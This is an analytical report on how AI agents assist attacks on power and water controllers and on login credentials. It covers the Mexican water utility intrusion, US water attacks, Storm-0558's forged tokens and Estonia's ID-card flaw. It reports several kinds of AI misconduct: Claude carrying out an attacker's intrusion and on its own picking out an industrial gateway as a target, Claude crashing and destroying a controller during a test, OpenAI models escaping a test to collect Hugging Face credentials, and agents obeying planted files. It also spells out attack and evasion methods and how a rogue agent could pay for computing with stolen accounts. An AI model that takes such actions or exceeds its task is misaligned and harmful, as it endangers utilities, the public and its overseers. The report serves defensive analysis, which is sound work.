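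Testing guesses worked well for the Astra models on Zero Energy, but it is risky on equipment that a wrong guess can destroy. If, hypothetically, one failed attempt in fifty disabled a controller, an agent that failed thirty times would have about a 45 per cent chance of disabling it (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45) before the attack could succeed.

Disabling a controller might suit a saboteur, but for a spy or an extortionist it is a failure, because it ends their access and brings an engineer to investigate. The attacker's intentions make little difference to the plant, because the pump or breaker has lost its controller either way, and a replacement for a fifteen-year-old device may be hard to find. An agent that meant only to look around could therefore cause an outage. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack can disrupt industrial systems, which may react badly to unexpected traffic.

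According to Forescout, an authorised agent that takes a wrong action on physical equipment is a more immediate danger than one that decides by itself to attack a controller. In Forescout's own experiment, Claude destroyed the device while doing what the researchers had asked. A utility that lets an agent test or maintain its controllers runs the same risk, even if nobody attacks it.

Mistakes can also give an attacker away. Claude's failed attempts repeatedly crashed the controller, and Forescout advises operators to watch for repeated crashes and for controllers that start sending unexpected messages. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts. Reading traffic and files is much harder to detect than running untested code on a controller, so defenders may miss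 an agent while it studies the plant and get their first clear warning when it starts to tamper with the equipment.

A controller crash warns of an attack only if someone recognises it as a warning, and old controllers sometimes fail on their own. An operator who restarts one without investigating gives the agent another attempt. A careful attacker would avoid alerting the plant by buying the same model of controller and testing the attack on it first, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly did with centrifuges. That takes money, time and usually a person to install the equipment, and it works only if the attacker already knows what equipment the plant has.

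## Real attacks on power and water operators

Hackers were cutting off electricity years before AI could help them. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional power distributors in Ukraine within about half an hour and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, attributes this and later attacks on the Ukrainian grid to Russia.

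The intruders had been preparing for at least six months. They got into the companies' office networks in the spring, then stole staff credentials and studied how each company ran its grid. During the attack they also disabled equipment that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews closed them by hand, and the power was back the same evening. Two months later, the companies still had not fully restored remote control.

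AI could make such an attack worse by shortening the months of preparation or making the damage last longer than an evening. Recent cases show some evidence of faster preparation but none of longer-lasting damage. In the table, "established" means investigators recovered AI-written material or officials state the use of AI as a fact. "Suspected" means the evidence is circumstantial, and "unsupported" means nobody has published any evidence.

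| Case | Known effect | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power distributors, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for one to six hours | None; the human benchmark |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Break-in to the office network; control systems not reached | Established |
| Small US water systems, July 2026 | Plants stopped for hours, some precautionary advice to boil water | Suspected |
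| Small British generator, July 2026 | Offline for four days; nobody lost power | Unsupported |
| Exposed US controllers, advisory of August 2026 | Reconnaissance and preparation | Established, for writing the attackers' scripts |

### The Mexican water utility

The best evidence comes from an intrusion that failed to reach its most dangerous target. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security later recovered a large store of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the part concerning the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts written by AI.

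The attacker used two commercial products. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran most of the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. After the initial break-in, the attacker told Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems, identified it and rated it an important target. The attacker had not asked it to look for industrial equipment and had shown no meaningful knowledge of any. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and made a large automated attempt to log in, which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had entered the control systems.

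Claude identified the server within hours of gaining access to the network. It built a toolkit of 17,000 lines and repaired it whenever something failed. A separate program for directing the hacked machines went from basic to professional in two days. This evidence from a real intrusion, rather than a cyber range, supports the fourth claim in the chain, that a system can adapt when something blocks it. But Claude was adapting to ordinary technical failures on the office network, and a login page stopped it at the boundary with the industrial systems.

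Claude acted under human direction, since a person chose the victim and set the tasks. An experienced intruder would probably have recognised the server too. AI matters more for intruders who came for something else, as this one apparently did, and would otherwise have overlooked it. Suppose one in twenty such intruders would notice an industrial gateway unaided, and nearly all would with AI. Attempts on control systems would then rise almost twentyfold, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

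Dragos concludes that AI made industrial systems more visible to people already inside an office network but gave them no new way to attack those systems. It also says it had not seen autonomous AI disrupt infrastructure in any of its investigations. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so its advice that firewalls and patches are no longer enough suits its business. Its remark that public discussion has sometimes amplified fear and hype about autonomous AI is more credible because it does not help sales. However, the intrusion happened before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a newer model might have got past the login page.

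### AI-written scripts aimed at exposed controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against one manufacturer's programmable logic controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat* (NSA, CISA, FBI and other agencies, 2026) reports that the attackers looked for controllers that were publicly reachable over the internet and had outdated software or weak protection. They used public information and known flaws. The most targeted sectors included energy, water, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

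The agencies believe that the attackers were mostly studying their targets and testing methods for disrupting them later. The attackers could both read and change data on controllers. This goes further than the Mexican case in one respect, because tools written with AI reached the devices that run physical equipment. The agencies list harms that such access could cause, from spoiled products to injured workers, but do not report that any of them happened.

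The agencies state the use of AI as fact but do not explain how they know. The claim is plausible because current models are good at writing short programs from public documentation. People found the controllers, chose among them and used the scripts, so AI did only the programmer's work. The agencies say that this "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed, but they give no measurement.

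Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, the security company behind the study of AI attack plans, gives a more alarming reading in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026). He describes the activity as the first half of an operation whose second half "is cheap once the first half is done". That is fair if the goal is to stop a pump, which an attacker who can write to a controller can often do at once. It is much less convincing if the goal is lasting damage, because that requires knowledge of the particular plant.

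### The attacks on small American water systems

On a Monday morning in late July 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*, report that for a time the town had only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less, and workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand.

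Attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota over those two days, counting only those where investigators confirmed malicious activity. Most never stopped supplying water. Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 people, lost its water system's communications until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running. A pump station outside Atlanta failed in the middle of the night, and officials briefly told residents to boil their water. By early August, at least 12 states had reported intrusions, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. However, ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption of supply or treatment.

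The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion. The United States and Iran had been at war for five months. In a separate warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies had already blamed an Iranian-affiliated group for disrupting controllers since at least March.

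AI use in the July attacks is suspected. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the AI-generated scripts in the August advisory targeted a kind of device that played a key part in the attacks on water systems. The connection is loose, because the advisory does not name the attackers and two groups can target the same popular product.

The July attacks can also be explained without AI. McLaughlin describes the victims as easy targets, with equipment on the open internet and, in some cases, the factory password still in place. An Iranian-affiliated group compromised at least 75 devices in a similar campaign that began in November 2023, when AI models were far weaker. Human preparation also explains a lot about the attacks. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by the security company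 Palo Alto Networks, which found that this group had spent 18 months preparing to attack American water utilities and the British energy sector. The group used no zero-day, because it could reach the controllers directly from the internet.

If people could stop a town's water plant through an unprotected controller, an AI model would not need to be exceptional to do the same. The laboratory agents that moved unfamiliar equipment within minutes had already done something harder. The weakness exists, but we lack evidence on whether an AI has exploited it at a working plant.

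### The British generator

A small British electricity generator went offline for four days, also in July, after a cyberattack that the Telegraph and the Financial Times linked to Iran. The government has not said publicly who was responsible, as Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) notes. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called the generator "tiny" and said nobody lost power.

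No published evidence supports claims that AI played a part in the attack. Sabin discusses it in an article about AI, but also reports that outsiders do not know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. James Griffiths, a former adviser to the British intelligence agency GCHQ, says in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) that nothing has come out about how the attack happened. One security specialist told Sabin, with medium confidence, that the same group was behind the British and American attacks. Even if that is right, it gives little reason to suspect AI was used in the British attack, because the suspicion that it was used in the American one is itself weak.

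The plant was down for at least sixteen times as long as any customer in Ukraine was without power, yet the public was unaffected. Harm therefore depends less on how long a plant is down than on how many people depend on it and what else can supply them.

### Why losing one plant is rarely a disaster

The cases can be compared in customer-hours, the number of customers cut off multiplied by the hours they go without service. The Ukrainian attack caused between 225,000 and 1.35 million customer-hours of lost service. Cutting off a million customers for two weeks would cause 336 million, about 250 times the upper figure. To do that much harm, an attacker has to overcome four things that protect the public even after a plant's controls are compromised.

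Stored water and spare generating capacity give operators time to respond to an attack. Braham's tower kept supplying water while workers dealt with the pump. If each of 1,700 people uses 400 litres a day, a tower holding 400,000 litres will last about 14 hours, or 28 if they halve their use. An attack on the pump harms households only if it lasts longer than the stored water. Electricity is harder to store, so grid operators keep generators in reserve, normally enough to cover the sudden loss of the largest one, and losing a very small one has little effect.

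Staff can also take over by hand. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that most of the affected utilities continued operating manually. A remote attacker cannot stop someone from turning a valve, and some operators deliberately keep manual control. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had chosen not to add internet-connected equipment to his system because keeping it secure would cost too much. This protection weakens as utilities automate and lose staff who know how to work without computers.

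Separate safety systems limit physical damage where plants have them, because taking over a controller doesn't disable them. The Iranian-affiliated attackers went after the protection inside the controllers. FBI, CISA, NSA and other agencies found that changes to the controllers' programs had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, which let equipment enter an unsafe state without warning the operators. At one American victim, the attackers left the normal program working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. An independent safety system, if the plant had one, could still have worked. The equipment that attackers targeted in August also included controllers designed for safety functions, so a safety system that uses the same product on the same network is not fully independent.

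The United States also has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, which differ in age and design, so an attacker who switches one off learns only part of what is needed to switch off the next. Operators doubt that anyone could poison a town's water remotely, though one told McLaughlin that a hacker might be able to burst a pipe.

### How local failures could become a national one

All four protections work best when one plant fails and everything around it keeps working. A much larger disaster might be possible because an attack could make many things fail together.

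Plants are less varied than their number suggests. Different industries buy the same controllers, which is why the July attacks had victims outside the water sector, Rob Lee, who runs Dragos, told McLaughlin. Plants also share the contractors who install and maintain their equipment, and a contractor who sets up remote access badly at one plant has probably done the same at the others. According to the August advisory, owners who rely on outside firms may not realise that their controllers are exposed.

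Shared weaknesses make a catastrophe more likely even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 100 plants has a 2 per cent chance of being knocked out. If they fail independently, the chance of losing ten or more is about one in 29,000. If they all depend on one contractor's set-up and fail together, the chance of losing all 100 is 2 per cent. The expected loss is two plants in both cases. A long record of small, scattered incidents could therefore be falsely reassuring, because it would look much the same in either case until the shared weakness failed.

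Attackers can already reach many operators at once. Lee could not recall an earlier case with "this many targets at once with operational impact". Newsday reported that coordinated attacks in Poland in December 2025 hit wind and solar farms and heating plants that serve almost 500,000 customers. The Polish authorities blamed hackers linked to the Russian services. Attackers can also gain access to many systems in advance and use it all on the same day. US officials have warned for years about Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that hides inside American infrastructure, possibly to disrupt it during a conflict.

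AI could change the benchmark most in the preparation stage. The attackers in Ukraine needed months to learn how three companies worked. If copies of an agent could each study a different utility, an attacker could prepare for hundreds in about the time it takes to prepare for one. Nobody has shown that an agent can learn a working plant well enough to do this, but the Mexican case suggests that finding a route to the control systems would be among the quicker steps.

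Attacks on many plants at once would also strain recovery. Manual control would still work fairly well as a protection, because each town's own staff can switch to it at the same time. But rebuilding the controllers usually takes outside specialists, and there are few of them. Ten specialists who can each restore one plant a day would finish 30 plants in three days, but they would need 150 days for 1,500 plants, which is only 1 per cent of American water and wastewater systems. Small utilities would probably wait longest. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes a new group that helps rural operators get support, but 24 states are not yet part of it.

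Sectors also depend on one another. Pumps and treatment works need electricity, many power stations need cooling water, and repair crews need telephones and fuel. Backup generators cover short outages but run out of diesel, and petrol stations can't pump fuel without power. Texas had a failure of this kind in February 2021 without any attack. During a winter storm, power cuts shut down some of the installations that supplied gas to power stations, which made the power shortage worse. Water systems lost pressure, and millions of people had to boil their water. The extreme cold affected all these systems at once, so the Texas failure doesn't show that hackers could start the same chain by attacking a few plants. An attack during such a storm would need to do much less to cause a similar failure than one on an ordinary day.

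The longest outages would come from destroyed equipment. A controller may take days to replace, but manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. Software can destroy heavy machinery under the right conditions, as US government engineers showed in a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, where they wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only remote commands. But they knew the machine and had set up the test so that nothing would stop them. On a live grid, an attacker would have to defeat protective devices at many sites before operators disconnected the equipment, and destroy more units than the utilities could replace from their spares.

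The opposing case is strongest on how many plants an attacker could disrupt at once and weakest on whether the disruption would last. Shared contractors and exposed controllers already let an attacker stop dozens of small plants in two days, and AI will probably make that cheaper. Extending the disruption from a day to a month would take either far more destruction than any cyberattack has caused or a new attack each time crews restored service. An agent that costs little to run could keep up repeated attacks for longer than a human team could, and it would outlast the staff of a utility with only two operators.

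## Stolen credentials and forged logins

At the Mexican water utility, a login page kept Claude out of the control systems. A valid password would have let it in. A login system checks the credential and usually has no other way to identify who is presenting it. An intruder with a stolen credential therefore gets all the account's rights, and the system records a successful login, as it would for the real owner.

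Defenders therefore have to look for odd behaviour in accounts that look legitimate, such as a login from a new country or the opening of files unrelated to the owner's job. These signs are weak because honest users also travel and change jobs, and because intruders are rare. Suppose a large organisation has a million logins a day, ten of them by an intruder. An alarm that catches 90 per cent of the intruder's logins and goes off for 0.1 per cent of the honest ones will sound about 1,009 times a day, and the intruder will have triggered only nine of those alarms.

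Credentials also get people from the office network into the plant. The firewall between the two has to let some people through, such as engineers working from home and suppliers who maintain the equipment, so it also lets through anyone who has their logins. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 used stolen staff credentials in this way. An agent may not need to know how to write an exploit for a controller if it can log in as the engineer who programs that controller.

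A stolen password can stop a physical service even if the thief never reaches the systems that control it. In late April 2021, criminals got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, then its chief executive, told the US Senate that they had used an old remote-access account that needed only a password to log in. When the criminals launched ransomware on 7 May, the company shut down the pipeline for about five days as a precaution.

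### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed an AI-run theft of credentials from the second quarter of that year. An attacker, apparently after money, broke into one organisation's cloud systems and used them as a base for stealing other organisations' credentials.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which the attacker supplied an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and written instructions that served as playbooks for several agents. The agents searched for vulnerable systems, fixed errors as they arose and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from, with no operator stepping in. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and carry out, and it yielded thousands of credentials.

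ITPro's opening sentence also credits the agents with the first break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker broke in first and assembled the agents afterwards. That account fits ITPro's own fuller description and is the safer reading. The six hours may also leave out some of the work, because the attacker already had the playbooks. The figure of "thousands" counts credentials and doesn't indicate how many still worked or what they gave access to.

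Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the campaign. Neither ITPro nor SiliconANGLE reports how it was first detected. The agents' traffic came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked like a legitimate organisation's traffic to everyone else.

CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers saw nothing new in the hacking techniques and considered the operation's speed and independence its important feature. The case supports the first two claims in the chain, finding a weakness and gaining entry, at least for familiar weaknesses. The agents' repairs are some evidence for the fourth claim, adapting when blocked, though errors blocked them rather than a defender's countermeasures. The attack was autonomous only in the mildest sense, since a person chose the aim and wrote the instructions. The fifth claim requires reaching a system that verifies identities,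 but the agents only took credentials that such systems had already issued.

Google's researchers added a caveat. SiliconANGLE reports that they had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider limits the caveat to pipelines that find and exploit zero-days from start to finish, which is easier to reconcile with a theft that ran for hours without an operator. Either version may already be out of date, because the Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, in November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

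Larger thefts have followed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, describes a campaign that lasted ten days, an average of more than one server a minute. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports the theft of passwords and other details from over 400 Latin American institutions, including banks.

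### The stolen Microsoft key

Storm-0558, a China-linked group, forged Microsoft login tokens in 2023. The victims included 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyber incidents. The group could read some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

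The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of when mailbox items were opened. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence. The team saw something unusual on 15 June 2023, and the alert went off several times the next day. Although the activity could have been normal and the alert had been wrong before, the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

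Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over somebody's device. It realised only on 26 June that the tokens had not come from its own identity system, although they carried a real Microsoft signature. Most of the other victims could not have worked this out themselves and depended on Microsoft to tell them.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and blamed a series of avoidable errors. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But the company replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old. A second flaw made the theft much worse. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but the email service also accepted it for company and government accounts, so the key could open essentially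 any account on the service worldwide.

The Board also criticised Microsoft for failing to detect the theft, lacking controls that other cloud providers had, and letting an employee of a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the group got the key, learned soon afterwards that it was inaccurate, and left it uncorrected for six months. A member of the Board credits Microsoft with significant efforts since then to improve its basic security (Joyce, 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

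When the Board finished its review, Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The breach shows how much a stolen key can do, but because nobody knows how hard the theft was, nobody can judge whether a present-day AI agent could repeat it. The group's record suggests the theft was difficult. Researchers have tracked the group's activities for more than 20 years, and investigators link it to earlier attacks on the login systems of Google and the security company RSA.

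### Many credentials or one issuer

The agents in 2026 collected credentials that belonged to many separate owners, whereas Storm-0558 had, in effect, gained the ability to issue logins.

| | Stealing many credentials | Compromising the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts within reach | Those whose credentials the thief has | Any account at a service that accepts the issuer's signature |
| A second check at login | Often stops the thief | Usually no help, because the forged token replaces the whole login |
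| Who can notice | The owner or the service | Mainly the issuer, or a customer with detailed logs |
| How the access ends | Each owner replaces a credential | The issuer withdraws the key and services stop accepting it |

Compromising an issuer gives an attacker far more reach than stealing individual logins, but the issuer can end that access with a single decision. After Microsoft invalidated the key Storm-0558 had used to forge logins in late June, the group almost immediately began sending deceptive messages to steal individual logins and try to get back into the same mailboxes.

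No single action can cancel all the credentials taken in a mass theft. Somebody has to find thousands of owners and persuade each of them to act. If a thief has 5,000 working credentials and 80 per cent of the owners replace theirs within a week, 1,000 still work. An attacker who wants to spend months studying power companies could find those 1,000 more useful than a master key that stops working the day someone notices it.

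Stolen ordinary credentials can also give an attacker a way into the issuer. In 2021, Storm-0558 captured a login token belonging to the engineer with the compromised laptop, used it to enter Microsoft's corporate network and looked for documents about identity systems. Microsoft suspects that this led to the theft of the key but has produced no evidence. The route is plausible in general, because someone at every issuer must have access to its signing system. If one in 100,000 stolen credentials belonged to such a person, a random haul of 50,000 would include at least one about 39 per cent of the time, though the thief would still have to recognise it. National identity systems, which whole populations rely on, also have issuers.

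### What AI speeds up

Finding the valuable credentials in a large haul used to take a lot of work. Google's researchers found an exposed server running an AI reconnaissance system called Recon, which CyberInsider says could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. A person spending two minutes on each would need about 20 working weeks. Ordinary software has tested stolen passwords in bulk for years, so not all of the time saved is due to AI. But a language model can also use names, files and messages to work out what an account is for and whether its owner might have access to a control room.

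AI also makes stolen material cheaper to read. A person who spent one minute on each of the 60,000 emails stolen from the State Department would need 1,000 hours. At 500 tokens each, the emails come to 30 million tokens, less than a third of what AISI allowed for a single run on its simulated company network. A model could read them all for between tens of dollars and a few hundred dollars.

Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on the service but opened only a tiny fraction of them. It was probably after particular people and wanted to stay unnoticed, but human spies also have limited time to read. An attacker with AI could read far more of the mail a stolen key opens. Reading mail from more organisations would also raise the risk of discovery, because each one might have an alert like the State Department's Big Yellow Taxi.

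Speed matters most when defenders need people to make decisions. Nine days passed between the State Department's first suspicion and the withdrawal of the key, long enough for 36 consecutive six-hour campaigns. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at the Google Threat Intelligence Group, predicts that criminals will turn to "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Google has a commercial interest in this prediction because it sells help with responding to attacks, but the gap between nine days and six hours supports it. Agents can also use many stolen accounts at once, so defenders who close one may be stopping only a small part of the intrusion.

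### What AI leaves difficult

Some credentials cannot be copied, no matter how well an agent reasons. A hardware-bound key is a secret number stored in a chip, either in a phone or in a small device that plugs into a computer. At each login, the service sends the chip a new random challenge, and the chip signs it without releasing the key. An agent that records the signed response cannot reuse it, because the next challenge will be different.

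The hardware check protects the login, but not necessarily the session that follows. After login, most services give the user's computer a token so that the user doesn't have to prove who they are at every click. A thief who copies that token can skip the hardware check. Services limit the damage by making tokens expire.

Short token lifetimes are very effective against a slow thief but much less so against a fast one. If tokens last an hour and a thief steals one at a random moment, it will have expired by the next morning. A criminal who takes 30 minutes to use it has an even chance of success, while an AI agent that takes two minutes will succeed 97 per cent of the time. The token's expiry still ends the access, unless the intruder has used the time to create a more lasting way in.

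A criminal group called TeamPCP already exploits tokens of this kind. According to Techzine's *Google*, its malicious software steals the tokens that automated systems use when they build and publish programs. The group then publishes harmful programs with valid certificates of origin. Such tokens typically last only minutes, but software can use them in that time.

Separate approval requires a second person to agree before anyone can take actions such as creating an administrator's account or changing a controller's program. If a thief has the credentials of a random 1% of employees, the chance of having both members of a particular pair is about one in 10,000. But thefts are rarely random, and a thief who empties a company's password store may get both people's credentials at once. An agent might also deceive the second person. If both people log in through the same identity provider, someone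 with its signing key can impersonate both. For the most dangerous actions, the approver needs a login that doesn't depend on that provider.

None of these measures would have stopped Storm-0558, because they protect users, not the issuer. If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule and its services had then rejected it, the key would have been useless two years before the group used it. Keeping a signing key inside dedicated hardware prevents copying, but an intruder who takes over the system that controls the hardware may still be able to request signatures.

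### Credentials that belong to software

Programs log in to systems, just as people do. A backup program needs access to the files it copies, and a billing system needs access to the meter readings. Security specialists call these programs' accounts and credentials machine identities. They are harder to protect than a person's login. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, as a person can. Its credential is often stored in a file or setting that the program can read, and an intruder on the same machine may be able to read it too. Programs also run all night, so a login at 3 a.m. doesn't look suspicious.

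Organisations tend to leave these credentials unchanged for years because nobody is sure what will stop working if they replace one, and the risk of an outage is more immediate and visible than the risk of a theft. Microsoft's experience with its signing keys is an extreme example of this.

CYFIRMA's *THE TRUST CASCADE* describes software credentials and delegated permissions as the main connection between otherwise separate systems. An intruder who starts with a stolen token might reach much the same data as one who starts with a compromised supplier. CYFIRMA sells information about such threats, but an incident in July 2026 supports this description. OpenAI models that escaped a test collected several credentials for internal services at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. GitGuardian comments that, apart from the attacker's identity, the incident could have been any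 breach of the past decade.

AI agents make the problem worse because they need many credentials to be useful. An AI office assistant may be able to read its user's email, edit documents and spend money. If it holds ten credentials and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10 per cent, assuming the leaks are independent.

An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's credentials without stealing them. Agents read web pages, messages and files written by strangers, and they sometimes mistake text in them for instructions. TeamPCP's malware plants files where AI coding assistants will read them, and the assistants may then run harmful programs without the developer noticing. Computer scientists call a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it a "confused deputy". Binding the key to hardware doesn't prevent this,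 because the attacker doesn't need to take the key. The logs may not reveal the attack either, because they show an authorised agent doing things it has permission to do.

Stolen credentials for AI services have themselves become valuable. Techzine reports that the average price of a stolen AI account doubled in 2026 and that thieves resell access at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. The security company Sysdig says victims' costs can exceed $100,000 a day. In April, another attacker used an exposed access token to rent high-performance AI chips at the victim's expense. Victims also paid for most of the campaign that took 50,000 logins.

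These thefts weaken one of the better arguments against a self-sustaining rogue agent, that it could not pay for computing or pass the identity checks needed to rent it. With a stolen account, the provider has already checked the account holder's identity, and the victim pays the bill. At $2 an hour per chip, $100,000 a day would rent about 2,000 H100s, far more than the first highly autonomous attackers should need. A bill that size would quickly attract attention, but an agent that used less computing or moved from one victim to the next could last longer.

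The most dangerous shortcut for a utility is to let an agent work under an engineer's login. The agent then has all the engineer's access rights, including ones its task doesn't require, and after an incident nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the engineer sent a command. Giving the agent its own account, with read-only access to one system, solves both problems. The utility must then track one more credential and cancel it when the agent is retired.

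## National digital identity: cards, signatures and enrolment

In 2017, Estonia learned that outsiders could in theory work out the secret keys of about 750,000 of its identity cards. The country's 1.3 million people use the cards to log in to public services and banks and to sign legally binding documents. Each card keeps its own signing key in a chip, so stealing one key could not open every account, as the theft of Microsoft's key did. But the cards all used the same make of chip, which had a flaw. The crisis, in which AI played no part, shows what happens when a country must quickly replace most of its people's credentials.

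### Why predictable keys undermine signatures

The cards used RSA, a common digital signature method. Each card picks two very large prime numbers as its secret signing key and publishes their product as its public key. If the card picks the primes at random, nobody can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so the manufacturer, Infineon, used a shortcut that gave every prime the same pattern. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that this pattern reduced the search for a card's primes to about 2³⁴, or 17 billion, possibilities. Breaking one key would take about 140 years on one processor, or about seven weeks on a thousand, and use about $1,000 worth of electricity.

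This attack let someone calculate a card's secret key from its public key, so keeping the secret key on the chip, which prevents copying, did not protect it. The attacker could then log in as the cardholder or sign in their name. The forged signature would pass every check, and the owner would still have the card and no reason to suspect anything.

### Suspension and renewal

An international team of researchers told the Estonian authorities about the flaw on 30 August 2017 and planned to publish the details on 30 October, which left two months to find a fix. Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would take at least a year, because Estonia would have to choose, program, test, certify and buy a new chip before issuing any cards.

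Cancelling the cards at once would have been safe but very disruptive. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis that draws on interviews with 41 closely involved experts, lists what would have suffered, including health records, tax services, financial transactions and document exchange within government.

The chips could also use elliptic-curve cryptography, a signature method that the flaw did not affect. Engineers wrote an update that made each card generate a new key with this method. The update came out on 25 October, and cardholders could install it at home with a card reader or go to a police service point.

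In mid-October officials still saw no reason to suspend the cards. They changed their minds after the researchers published, and suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards from 3 November. A certificate officially links a public key to a person, and services reject logins that use a suspended one. Unlike permanent cancellation, suspension let people reactivate their digital identity by renewing it. The cards remained valid as physical identity documents throughout.

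The renewal system could not cope at first. Taimar Peterkop, who ran the Information System Authority, said his agency had designed it for peacetime and "did not foresee a crisis", according to Postimees' *ID-card certificates to be suspended tonight*. The authorities extended opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres. By 8 December, people had renewed about 330,000 cards, roughly 9,000 a day, according to the agency's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Renewal made about 1,200 cards unusable, and the authorities had to replace them.

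The remaining renewals took much longer. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, so the average after early December was only about 1,500 a day. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts that total at 95 per cent of the cards that people used electronically. On 1 April, officials permanently cancelled the certificates of nearly 300,000 other cards, most of which nobody had used online for a year.

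Estonia responded quickly compared with other countries that used the same chips. Slovakia, for example, required all its cardholders to go to an office. But the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says the damage would have been much worse if the chips had supported only one kind of cryptography. It also says that the warning should have come from the chip's vendor or through international channels, and that both failed. Postimees' *Cyber lollygagging cost the state millions* cites a letter of 15 June 2017 in which a senior Estonian official asked a businessman who made the cards about a "very interesting new topic". If the topic was the flaw, the official knew of it more than two months before the researchers' warning.

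### Why nobody impersonated a nation

The Information System Authority knows of no case in which anyone used the flaw to abuse an Estonian identity. Abuse could have gone unnoticed, since a successful forgery would have looked genuine. But mass impersonation is very unlikely, because an attacker had to break each card separately. Breaking 760,000 cards at 140 processor-years each would keep a million processors busy for more than a century, and the electricity would cost $760 million.

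Officials also made the attack harder by restricting access to the database of public keys, which an attacker needed to begin, and by suspending the cards four days after the planned publication date. When the government first announced the problem, Schneier (2017) guessed in *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* that it was worse than the politicians were saying. He was right about the danger to selected victims, because $1,000 is a trivial price for the signature of a minister or the head of a power company.

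The threat to individuals had already been shown in practice. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that a University of Tartu researcher had cracked a card a few months earlier and used it to fake a signature. He used a different weakness. *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* (Parsovs, 2020) describes what is probably the same case, in which a manufacturing fault had corrupted some public keys and fully exposed one card's secret key.

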